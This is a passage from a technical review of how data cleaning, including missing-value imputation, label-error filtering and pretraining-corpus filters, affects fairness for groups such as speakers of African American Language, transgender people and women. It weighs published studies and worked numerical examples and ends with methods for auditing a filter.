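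Bhatti and colleagues compared deleting incomplete records with three ways of filling in the blanks, using four types of model. They created blanks in half of the records in the German credit, AdultCensus and COMPAS data, placing them at random, more often in the disadvantaged group, or depending on the missing value itself. Where the method made a significant difference, deletion most often gave the smallest gaps between groups, while filling in the most common value, or a value copied from similar people, gave the largest. Which people had the blanks made little difference. Deletion clearly reduced accuracy only in the German data, where it would have shrunk a training set of about 667 people to roughly 333.

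Differences in the test data probably explain part of the conflict. Bhatti and colleagues tested on complete records, so a method did well only if it taught the model the right pattern. If the developer fills in the most common value for capital gains for half of the people, the model learns that people with that value have very mixed incomes, which is wrong for the complete records it is tested on. Deletion leaves fewer examples, but they are accurate. Arif Khan and colleagues also tested on incomplete records, where a model needs some way to deal with blanks.

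They also found that the recall gap could change unpredictably when the pattern or number of blanks differed between training and use. A developer who checks a method only once, before release, may therefore miss a later change in the gap if applicants start leaving different questions unanswered.

Gaps between groups can also shrink for bad reasons. In *Data Quality and Fairness*, Azzalini, Cappiello and colleagues (2023) blanked out up to 90% of the values in AdultCensus and filled them in by drawing from each column's existing distribution. Their fairness measures improved as the share of invented values rose. This is probably because invented values carry less information about each person, so a model trained on them is less able to tell men from women or high earners from low earners. When they instead filled the blanks with each column's rarest value, fairness improved until about 60%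 of the values were invented, then dropped quickly.

### Can a developer choose a safe technique?

Guha and colleagues also asked whether choosing the cleaning technique carefully could avoid the harm. They examined 40 cases, each combining one dataset and attribute, one kind of error and one measure of the gap. In 37 cases, at least one technique did not worsen fairness. In 23, at least one improved it, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy.

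The figure of 37 is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes techniques that had no significant effect, and the researchers identified the good ones after seeing all the results. A developer has to choose a technique beforehand, using validation data, and would need to know which group each person belongs to in order to pick a good one. Developers usually pick whatever gives the highest accuracy, which for outliers would often mean no cleaning at all.

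Filling in blank categories with a dummy value improved fairness in 27 cases, against 22 for the alternative. The dummy value lets the model use the blank itself as information. In the Folk data, for example, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them, and replacing the blank with the most common occupation would hide that.

The type of model also mattered. Cleaning improved both fairness and accuracy in 16.0% of comparisons for logistic regression but only 1.9% for boosted decision trees, which are more flexible. For all three model types, cleaning worsened fairness in about a third of comparisons. Bhatti and colleagues found smaller gaps with random forests, another tree-based method, than with logistic regression, so changing the model may help more than changing the cleaning.

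The label results are the hardest to generalise. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that no single label-error detector works reliably across tables, and that the performance of even strong methods based on confident learning varies a lot between datasets and noise levels. A different detector could have flipped different people's labels and moved the gaps the other way.

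Other researchers use the same kind of detector to narrow gaps, by removing labels that look biased. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) does this with confident learning. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, adapted the method to biased labels and tested it on hate-speech data, where annotators' prejudices affect the labels. They report that it identified the biased labels and outperformed competing approaches. *GFLC* (2025) corrects such labels and keeps the examples. These methods assume that a disadvantaged group's labels are often wrong. Where that is true, a filter that finds the errors can help the group.

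## Whose text is removed when language-model training data is filtered?

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from trillions of words. Nobody can read that much text, so developers leave nearly all of the cleaning to automatic filters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The actual next word serves as the label, so there are few wrong labels to find in the usual sense. Developers instead look for bad documents, such as spam, lists of search terms, pornography and abuse, and delete them whole. Most of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A false removal here means deleting a document that a careful reader would have kept.

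### How the filters work

Most developers start with language identification. A small program estimates the probability that a document is in English, and the developer drops every document below a cutoff. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested four such programs and six quality filters on pages from 10.3 million websites that describe the person or organisation behind them. CLD2, one of the language programs, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed an initial check for English. Some English pages scored low because they contained foreign names of people, places and products. Others gave the same content in two languages, which lowers the score of the whole document. Pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four programs after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

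A word blocklist deletes any document that contains a listed word. The best-known example is the list of mainly sexual terms used to filter C4, a web corpus that Google built and several later corpora include. Because the filter ignores context, it deletes sex education along with pornography. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a benchmark of such filters, cites a 2021 audit in which Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

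Perplexity filters use a small language model, often one trained on Wikipedia, and drop the documents it predicts badly. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that the model gives to each word. If every word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If one of those words has a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity doubles to about 20. A construction that is normal in a dialect but rare on Wikipedia can therefore make a whole passage look like noise. Loss trimming drops correct examples that follow an unfamiliar pattern for the same reason.

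Quality classifiers learn to separate a reference collection from random web pages. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. Such a classifier measures how closely a page resembles the reference collection, which depends in large part on the page's subject. When Lucy and colleagues used a copy of the GPT-3 filter to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the model-based quality filters. Lucy and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Gururangan and colleagues (2022), which found that the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to high-school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

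Filtering does not always favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters Lucy and colleagues studied removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. For example, a set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. A country's wealth did not predict its filter scores either.

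Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that annotators have marked as abusive or not, so they can learn the annotators' errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive. Classifiers can also learn to treat a harmless word, such as "gay", as a sign of abuse if it appears mostly in abusive training comments.

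### Sixteen filters and African American Language

African American Language is the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit, and "he at home" needs no "is". In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used an automatic classifier to look for it in 12 open pretraining corpora. Its share of documents ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which does little filtering, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. These corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

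C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without its blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the number of documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The classifier makes many mistakes, but three native speakers also checked a sample and found the language more often in the deleted documents than in the ones that stayed. The blocklist also made sentences without "is", the most common grammatical feature before filtering, far less common.

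Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, including language-identification programs, toxicity and quality classifiers, a perplexity filter and large language models prompted to rate text. From RedPajama-v2, they took documents that the dialect classifier marked as African American Language with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number marked as white-aligned English. They put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the averages. Thirteen filters gave African American Language lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

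Thirteen out of 16 is a consistent result, but there are three reasons for caution:

- The experiment compared average scores, not removals. Two groups with different averages can lose similar shares of their documents if the cutoff is low enough to catch only obvious junk.
- The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average (510 against 785 in the paper's units). Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on nearly all model-based filters, so length may account for part of the gap.
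- Many of the documents may not have been African American Language at all. When the annotators checked C4, they found features of the dialect in 31% of the documents with a classifier probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters were partly marking down real junk.

A second experiment avoided the last problem by using African American Language texts of known origin: transcripts of recorded speech, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. Most filters therefore gave lower scores to lyrics and tweets, which are easier to find online than transcripts of everyday speech. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. But the experiment had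 no mainstream English lyrics or tweets for comparison, so it can't show how much of a low score comes from the dialect and how much from the format.

Keeping more of this text would not necessarily help the people who speak the dialect. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 documents that showed its features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Even after the blocklist was applied, the annotators judged about 29% of the text inappropriate for a model to produce and about 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes, although their agreement on these two questions was only slightly better than chance. The blocklist did remove many such documents, as its designers intended.

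### Mentions of transgender people, women and other groups

A filter can also delete text because of whom it is about. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters on sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. Two are word lists, Shutterstock (the list of sexual terms used for C4) and Hatebase (a list of slurs). The other two are classifiers, the toxicity classifier from Dolma (an open pretraining corpus) and HateBERT (a model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse). The researchers matched names and identity terms to a public database to identify whom each sentence mentioned. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged.

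| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters erase marginalised groups, but among the pretraining filters, only the Shutterstock list shows a large gap for transgender people or women. Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people, and the Dolma classifier flagged the two at nearly the same rate.

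The percentages are also much higher than the share of ordinary text these filters would delete because, according to the paper's description, they were calculated only from sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 300 of 1,000 about cisgender people. If the Shutterstock list flags 77 of the 100 and 146 of the 300, its rates are 77% and 49%, almost exactly as in the audit. But it would delete 7.7% of all the sentences about transgender people and 14.6% of those about cisgender people.

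The figures don't fully fit that description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. The rates for cisgender people and for men each add up to only 77%. Either some sentences came from outside the flagged set, or the researchers used one cutoff to select the sentences and another to calculate the rates. The table is therefore weak evidence about how much text each group loses.

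Flag rates don't show how many of the flagged sentences deserved removal. Pornographic sites use words for transgender people and for women as categories, and a list of sexual terms is meant to catch those pages. The figures for Central America suggest the same problem, since the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning the region and Hatebase flagged 0.2%. Rates this extreme may come from many near-identical advertisements rather than from ordinary writing about Central America.

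The audit's human check only partly addresses this question. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and judged whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, including a medical explanation of how to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These sentences are likely to be more debatable than a typical flagged sentence, so the 88.5% probably overstates the filters' overall error rate. The two students agreed with each other 85% of the time, and the paper doesn't break their verdicts down by the group mentioned.

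The sentences in this audit are about a group but were not necessarily written by its members. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a group's own language in *SLAyiNG*. They collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, and kept only those that annotators considered harmless. The Dolma classifier flagged 7.8% of them as toxic, and ToxiGen's HateBERT, a hate-speech detector, flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some drag slang with roots in Black and Latino communities, such as "throw shade", scored just as high. The Dolma classifier flagged fewer harmless sentences, but it also caught only 29% of the harmful ones in a separate test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences.

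### What filtering achieves

Developers filter training data because filtering improves the results they measure. To test toxicity filtering, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model four times, once on the whole C4 corpus and three times on C4 filtered with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then had each model continue each prompt in a set 25 times and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored as toxic.

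| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, toxic prompt | Toxic continuation, harmless prompt | Toxic text, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Toxicity score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Toxicity score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Toxicity score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

The researchers used Perspective API both to choose the training documents and to score the results, which favours the filter, but human raters also found less toxicity after the interventions. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely toxic than not according to the classifier. The mildest filter removed 15% of the corpus and the strictest removed 78%, so the great majority of the deleted documents were probably harmless.

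Quality filtering instead aims to get a better model from limited text and computing power. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training several times on a small, strictly filtered collection is a practical way to build German language models of up to a billion parameters. The study did not test for demographic bias and recommends that future work do so. Most developers judge a filter by the resulting model's scores on general benchmarks. As Deas and colleagues point out, these benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which contain little African American Language. A filter can therefore delete nearly all text in the dialect without lowering the scores developers use to judge the filter.

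The benefits of filtering also depend on how much text is removed and what is done to the model afterwards. A 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, cited in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) adds that such filtering lowers scores on most question-answering tasks. In its experiments, adding posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, made the pretrained model more toxic but also gave it a clearer internal representation of toxicity. This made it easier to steer the model away from toxic output later. Up to a certain share of 4chan data, the final model was less toxic than one trained without any.

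### Does the trained model get worse for the people whose text was removed?

Scores and deletion rates describe only the data. To show that a filter harms the model, researchers need to compare models trained with and without it, testing them separately on each group's text. Welbl and colleagues did this and found that reducing toxicity raised the model's loss on ordinary text, and raised it more on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. A model with a higher loss on a dialect predicts it less well, and probably also understands and continues it less well.

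This is direct evidence, but it comes from one small 2021 model and from filters much stricter than a typical blocklist. Deleting up to 78% of the corpus also leaves less varied text to learn from, and a smaller corpus alone would probably hurt performance on rare kinds of text the most. A third model, trained on a random 22% of C4, would separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of the filter's choices, as the random-removal control did in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. If it did just as badly on African American Language, the cause would be the amount of text deleted and not which documents the filter chose.

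Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) report similar but indirect evidence in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested four ways to make the output of GPT-2, an already trained model, less toxic. One method, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, further training on comments marked as non-toxic, is closer to a pretraining filter, and it also raised perplexity more on African American Language and identity mentions. Human raters found that the detoxified models continued prompts in African American Language less well than prompts in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues attribute these gaps to toxicity data that labels the dialect and identity terms as toxic too often. Pretraining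 filters often rely on similar data, but they act much earlier, when the model can still learn about a group from the documents that remain.

The more recent *SLAyiNG* reports a correlation. Veloso and colleagues measured how well a model trained on the Dolma corpus predicted sentences containing each queer slang term. The model did worse on terms whose sentences had low scores from Dolma's quality filter, but not significantly worse on terms with high toxicity scores. The researchers suggest that quality filters, rather than toxicity filters, may keep queer slang out of the data. Another explanation is that unusual wording both lowers the quality score and makes a sentence hard for any model to predict, with or without a filter.

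They also trained a similar model further on about 2,700 of their sentences, which cut its loss on the slang from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text). So a lack of examples is at least part of the problem, and adding a fairly small number helps, although some of the gain may come from the model getting used to subtitles and Reddit posts in general.

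Gaps in a finished chatbot are even harder to trace to a filter, because later training can also create them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, which shape how a chatbot writes by scoring its answers during that later training. These models were 4% less accurate on average for text in African American Language, and they often rated such text below its mainstream equivalent. Even if a developer restored every deleted document, the chatbot could still handle the dialect badly.

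## When do robustness and fairness conflict, and how can one tell?

Filters for suspicious data widened the gaps between groups in some of these experiments, narrowed them in others, and often changed them little. Much of this variation comes from a few quantities that a developer can estimate for each group.

### The trade for one group

Take a group with *n* training examples and two possible labels. Its noise rate is *e*, and within this group the filter has a catch rate of *c* and a false removal rate of *f*. After filtering, the group has

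$$K = n(1-e)(1-f)\ \text{correct examples and}\quad W = n\,e\,(1-c)\ \text{wrong ones.}$$

The group's new noise rate is *W* / (*K* + *W*). The filter has usually left the group with cleaner data but less of it, so judging the tradeoff requires a common scale for quantity and quality.

Learning theory offers one for the simplest kind of noise, in which every label has the same chance *e* of being flipped, whatever the example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. A rule with a true error rate of *r* disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*). At 10% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%. The noise has shrunk a difference of 5 points to 4. The number of examples needed to detect a difference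 grows with one over its square, so *n* noisy examples are worth about *n*(1 − 2*e*)² clean ones. In terms of *K* and *W*,

$$\text{useful size} = \frac{(K-W)^2}{K+W}$$

In the worked example, group B starts with 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, a useful size of 640. The filter leaves 630 correct and 30 wrong, which reduces B's useful size by 15%, to about 545. It increases group A's useful size by 41%, from 5,760 to 8,100.

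A 15% loss would not explain a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%. The formula treats the lost examples as random, but all 270 of B's lost correct examples came from its distinct region. In the ordinary part of B, the useful size rises from 448 to 630. In the distinct region, it starts at 192, and then no correct examples are left at all. (The formula gives 30 there, because squaring hides the fact that all 30 remaining labels are wrong.)

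The same theory shows why patterned removals are more dangerous than random errors. As long as the noise rate *e* is below one half, a rule's expected error on the noisy labels, *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*), increases with its true error *r*. Random noise therefore never changes which rule fits best on average, though it does increase the number of examples needed to find that rule. A filter can change which rule fits best. Before filtering, a rule that includes B's exception matches 90% of the labels, and A's simple rule matches 87.6%. After filtering, the rule with the exception matches 99.7%, and A's simple rule matches 100%. Collecting more data and filtering it the same way would not fix this.

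The formula also gives a break-even point for a filter that drops every label the model disagrees with. Both of the filter's rates follow from the model's error rate on the group, so filtering increases the group's useful size only if that error rate is below a limit that depends on the noise.

| Noise rate in the group | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest model error rate at which filtering still increases useful size | 2.9% | 12.7% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 40.7% |

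When few labels are wrong, the filter does more harm than good only if the model's error rate is more than about three times the labels' error rate. At 30% label noise, that threshold falls to about 1.4 times. This test is lenient because it treats the removals as random.

### Conditions that produce a conflict

The harm from filtering depends on how far a group's pattern departs from the majority's. A small group that follows the same rule as everyone else has no special reason to lose correct examples. In the worked example, the filter helps the 700 ordinary members of B as much as it helps A. The harm depends on the share of the group that the model gets wrong, which was 30% in B. If it had been 10%, B's accuracy would have been 90% with or without the filter, because the gain for 900 people would have offset the loss for the other 100. Accuracy for those 100 would still have fallen from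 90% to zero.

Group size matters mainly because a model gains little overall accuracy by learning a small group's pattern. A small group also has less data to spare. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which inverted images were the small group, making up 30% of the data. The researchers trained networks with three methods designed for noisy labels and measured calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The large group's calibration held up until more than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but the small group's suffered even at low noise rates. This result alone doesn't show that the small group would have done better with ordinary training.

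Suppose all the wrong labels are in group A. The filter still removes the 300 members of B whose correct labels contradict A's rule, and B gets no benefit.

Whether a filter harms a small group depends on how strict it is and what it measures. Removing more examples than there are errors can delete a small group entirely, and when a filter has several thresholds, one of them can cause most of the loss. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined a dataset for robots that have to detect workers on solar construction sites. Their filter rejected people who were detected with low confidence or whose estimated joint positions were too uncertain. Workers who were kneeling or deeply bent over made up only 2.2% of the examples it kept. By four measures, the filter passed these workers at between 0.26 and 0.66 times the rate of everyone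 else. If those ratios are right, such workers were between about 3% and 8% of the data before filtering. Relaxing the joint-uncertainty threshold reduced the difference, while changing the detection threshold had much less effect. The strict joint threshold was unnecessary for training a person detector, because a worker's outline can be good enough for that even when the joints are uncertain.

Whether robustness and fairness conflict can depend on the fairness measure. Suppose the two labels are equally common in every part of the worked example. The filtered model then gives half of each group the positive label, so the demographic-parity gap is zero before and after filtering, but the equal-opportunity and predictive-parity gaps each grow from zero to 30 points. In tests by Guha and colleagues, flipping suspected labels mostly narrowed the recall gap but widened the precision gap more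 often than it narrowed it.

### When the errors really are in the small group

If a small group has more wrong labels than the others, and the errors are random, filtering can help the group a lot. Suppose 30% of the labels in a group of 1,000 are wrong, but the model is wrong about only 5% of the group. Filtering increases the group's useful size from 160 to about 620. The filter may remove a third of the group's data, far more than it removes from other groups, and still narrow the gap.

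Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, use "label bias" to mean that recorded labels differ from the truth at different rates in different groups. One of their examples is heart disease, which doctors miss more often in women than in men. When such errors follow a pattern that a model can recognise, they look to the model like correct labels.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded 240 of these 400 as unqualified. All the other labels are right. A model that can identify the group's qualified members predicts "unqualified" for them, because that matches 60% of their labels. The filter removes the 160 correct "qualified" labels, which disagree with the model, and keeps all 240 wrong ones. The group's noise rate rises from 24% to 29%, and its remaining labels agree perfectly with the model.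 If the managers had mislabelled only 160 of the 400, the model would have predicted "qualified" and the filter would have removed every error. The filter keeps the errors and removes the correct labels when the model can identify a part of the data in which more than half of the labels are wrong.

The conflict also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If it can't, and a much larger group contains 3,600 qualified people with correct labels, then 94% of all the qualified people have correct labels, and the filter will catch all 240 errors. Leaving group membership out of the data may therefore help, but other features often reveal it.

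Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested a detector of label bias on models that outline objects in images. In a set of 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the recorded outlines for some or all of the women, then used a version of confident learning to look for label errors. The rate of suspected errors stayed around 3% for men but rose for women, from 3.1% with none of their outlines altered to 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. When the researchers altered all of the women's outlines, the detector's signal weakened because the model had learned to draw shrunken outlines itself. The more outlines they altered, the more clearly the model's internal representation separated women from men.

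Two standard methods for training on noisy labels did not narrow the gap between men and women on the faces. When half of the women's outlines were altered, the gap in overlap between predicted and true outlines was 5.5 points with ordinary training, and 6.6 and 5.8 points with the noise-robust methods. When all of the women's outlines were altered, the gap was about 21 points with every method. On skin-lesion images, the same two methods narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to about 14.6.

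Other detectors probably have a similar limit. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) scored chest X-rays by how much each one affects the model's predictions. Mislabelled images consistently scored higher, but the researchers had flipped only 20% of the labels in one class, so a clear majority were still correct.

### Equal rates on biased labels

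A developer who suspects that a filter widens a gap might require the model to have equal error rates across groups, but this can also do harm if the labels are biased. The first theorem in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) concerns two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with random label errors. If a single rule must have equal recall on the recorded labels of both groups, it has to give the positive label to qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. This happens because the errors make any useful rule appear to have lower recall in the noisy group.

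Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the women's labels in AdultCensus and left the men's unchanged. They then trained a model with and without an equal-recall requirement.

| On true labels | Women, no requirement | Women, equal recall | Men, no requirement | Men, equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False-positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
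| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The accuracy figures are consistent only if the "positive" label means the lower income. The model therefore met the requirement by classifying nearly everyone as a low earner, including 84% of the high-earning men. Both groups lost accuracy, but the men lost more, even though their labels were all correct.

The paper's next two theorems are less reliable. One states that if noise rates are the same in every group, equalizing error rates on the recorded labels also equalizes them on the true ones. The other gives the size of the true gap when noise rates differ:

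$$\text{true recall gap} = (\text{recorded recall} - \text{recorded false-positive rate}) \times \text{difference in noise rates}$$

Here the noise rate is the share of true positives whose label is wrong. Both theorems assume that the model's prediction depends on the true label only through the recorded one. This assumption fits a model that has memorised its labels, but not one that has learned the real pattern. For example, if a model predicts every true label correctly, 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, and half the group is truly positive, then recall measured against the recorded labels is 90%. The relation behind the formula gives a true recall of 82%, but the actual figure is 100%.

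For a model that has learned the real pattern, equal noise rates are harmless only if base rates are also equal. If 10% of labels are flipped at random in two groups, one where 50% of people are truly positive and one where 20% are, a perfect model has a recorded recall of 90% in the first group and 69% in the second. A developer who forced these rates to match would make the model worse. Unequal noise also distorts these rates. When Wang and colleagues trained models to have equal odds on AdultCensus, flipping 10% to 40% of the women's labels raised the gap on clean test data from 0.5 points to between 3.8 and 7.2.

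Calibration is easier to preserve under label noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that if people with the same score have the same rate of positive recorded labels in every group, and noise rates are equal across groups, then their true rates are also equal, even if the groups' base rates differ. When noise rates differ between groups, this generally fails. Suppose 30% of the men and 30% of the women with a certain risk score have a recorded diagnosis of heart disease, but doctors missed a quarter of these women's cases and none of the men's. The true rate is then 40% for the women and 30% for the men.

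### Labels on which people disagree

Catch rates and false removal rates assume that each example has a true label. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive, people disagree even after careful reading. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which better procedures can reduce, from disagreement that arises because the task draws on people's beliefs and experience. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence implies another persisted as they collected more ratings.

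*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked for misreading in HateXplain, a set of posts each labelled by three people, who also highlighted the words behind their decision. On posts where annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", the highlights of those who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as the highlights of those who agreed (0.57). Some annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. Careless reading therefore probably doesn't explain most of the split. But the dataset has no information about who the annotators were, so we can't tell from it whether the dissenters shared a background.

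Suppose 80% of annotators consider a type of post harmless and 20% consider it offensive, and each judgement is a separate training example. The "offensive" labels then have the higher loss, so loss trimming removes them first, just as it would remove typing errors.

Majority voting has much the same effect before training begins. With five annotators drawn at random from that population, the view held by 20% wins only 6% of the time. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 annotators, some of whom answered at random part of the time. Standard methods for estimating each annotator's reliability treat departures from the consensus as mistakes. The more items the two groups disagreed on, the less accurately these methods recovered the minority's view, though they remained accurate for the majority. A model that estimated one answer per group recovered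 most of both groups' views. It assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer when paying attention, which is more realistic for the simulation than for real people.

Adding annotators doesn't necessarily help. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority voting can amplify a bias that annotators share. For example, if every annotator independently gives the favourable label 55% of the time for one group and 45% for another, each annotator has a gap of 10 points. A majority vote of five has a gap of about 19 points, and a vote of 25 about 39. As the crowd grows, the gap does converge to the one in the true labels if enough annotators are competent. If the rest might always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be right at least 80% of the time for each group's cases.

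Dissent isn't always a reason to keep a label. Ivey and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Someone has to decide whose judgement the model should follow, and dropping high-loss labels leaves that decision to the majority.

### How to audit a filter

Five checks can show whether a filter is harming a group. None is reliable alone, because different problems can produce the same result on a check. The table shows what a developer would find for a group B of 1,000 people in three situations. The first is the worked example. In the second, 34% of B's labels are wrong at random and the model is right about everyone. The third is the biased hiring record. In all three, the final classifier copies the label of the nearest training example.

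| Reading for group B | Worked example | Many random errors | Biased records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples removed | 34% | 34% | 16% |
| Share of removed examples that were wrong | 21% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of kept examples that are wrong | 5% | 0% | 29% |
| Accuracy on true labels, with filter | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy on true labels, removed examples restored | 90% | 66% | 76% |
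| Accuracy on recorded labels, with filter | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels, removed examples restored | 82% | 55% | 81% |

**Compare removal rates.** This is the cheapest check. In the worked example, the filter removes 10% of A and 34% of B. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of harm. An identity in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* explains why:

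$$\text{share removed} = \text{noise rate} \times \frac{\text{catch rate}}{\text{filter's precision}}$$

The filter's precision, the share of removed examples that were wrong, doesn't distinguish the worked example from the second situation, because B's 34% fits both. In the worked example, 10% of B's examples are wrong, and the filter removes 70% of those and 21% of B overall. In the second situation, 34% are wrong and the filter removes every example, right or wrong. Similar removal rates aren't reassuring either, since the filter removes only 16% of the biased records, but all the ones it removes are correct.

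The rate also depends on how hard the data are and when the model scores them. In the same paper, after two passes through the data, a model disagreed with 8.8% of the labels in a clean 100-class dataset but only 1.1% in a clean 10-class one. After 40 passes, it had memorised the labels and disagreed with less than 2% of them, even when between 8% and 58% were wrong.

If nobody recorded group membership, a developer has to infer it, and the signals the filter used to reject examples are a poor basis for that. Agarwal and colleagues first sorted the rejected workers by pose using the same uncertain joint estimates that had led to their rejection. The rejected examples appeared to contain many more kneeling workers. But when the researchers added similar errors to poses they trusted, about as many workers were misread as kneeling, so the errors alone could have produced the difference. They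 had to use other evidence of pose, such as the shape of the box around each worker.

A developer can check the filter by having careful annotators relabel 100 of the 340 examples it removed from B. They should find about 21 wrong labels, with a 95% margin of error of 8 points either way, which is enough to distinguish B's 21% from A's 100%. Relabelling 100 of the kept examples as well lets the developer estimate both of the filter's error rates. In B, about 270 of the removed examples and 630 of the kept ones are correctly labelled, so the false removal rate is 270 out of 900, or 30%.

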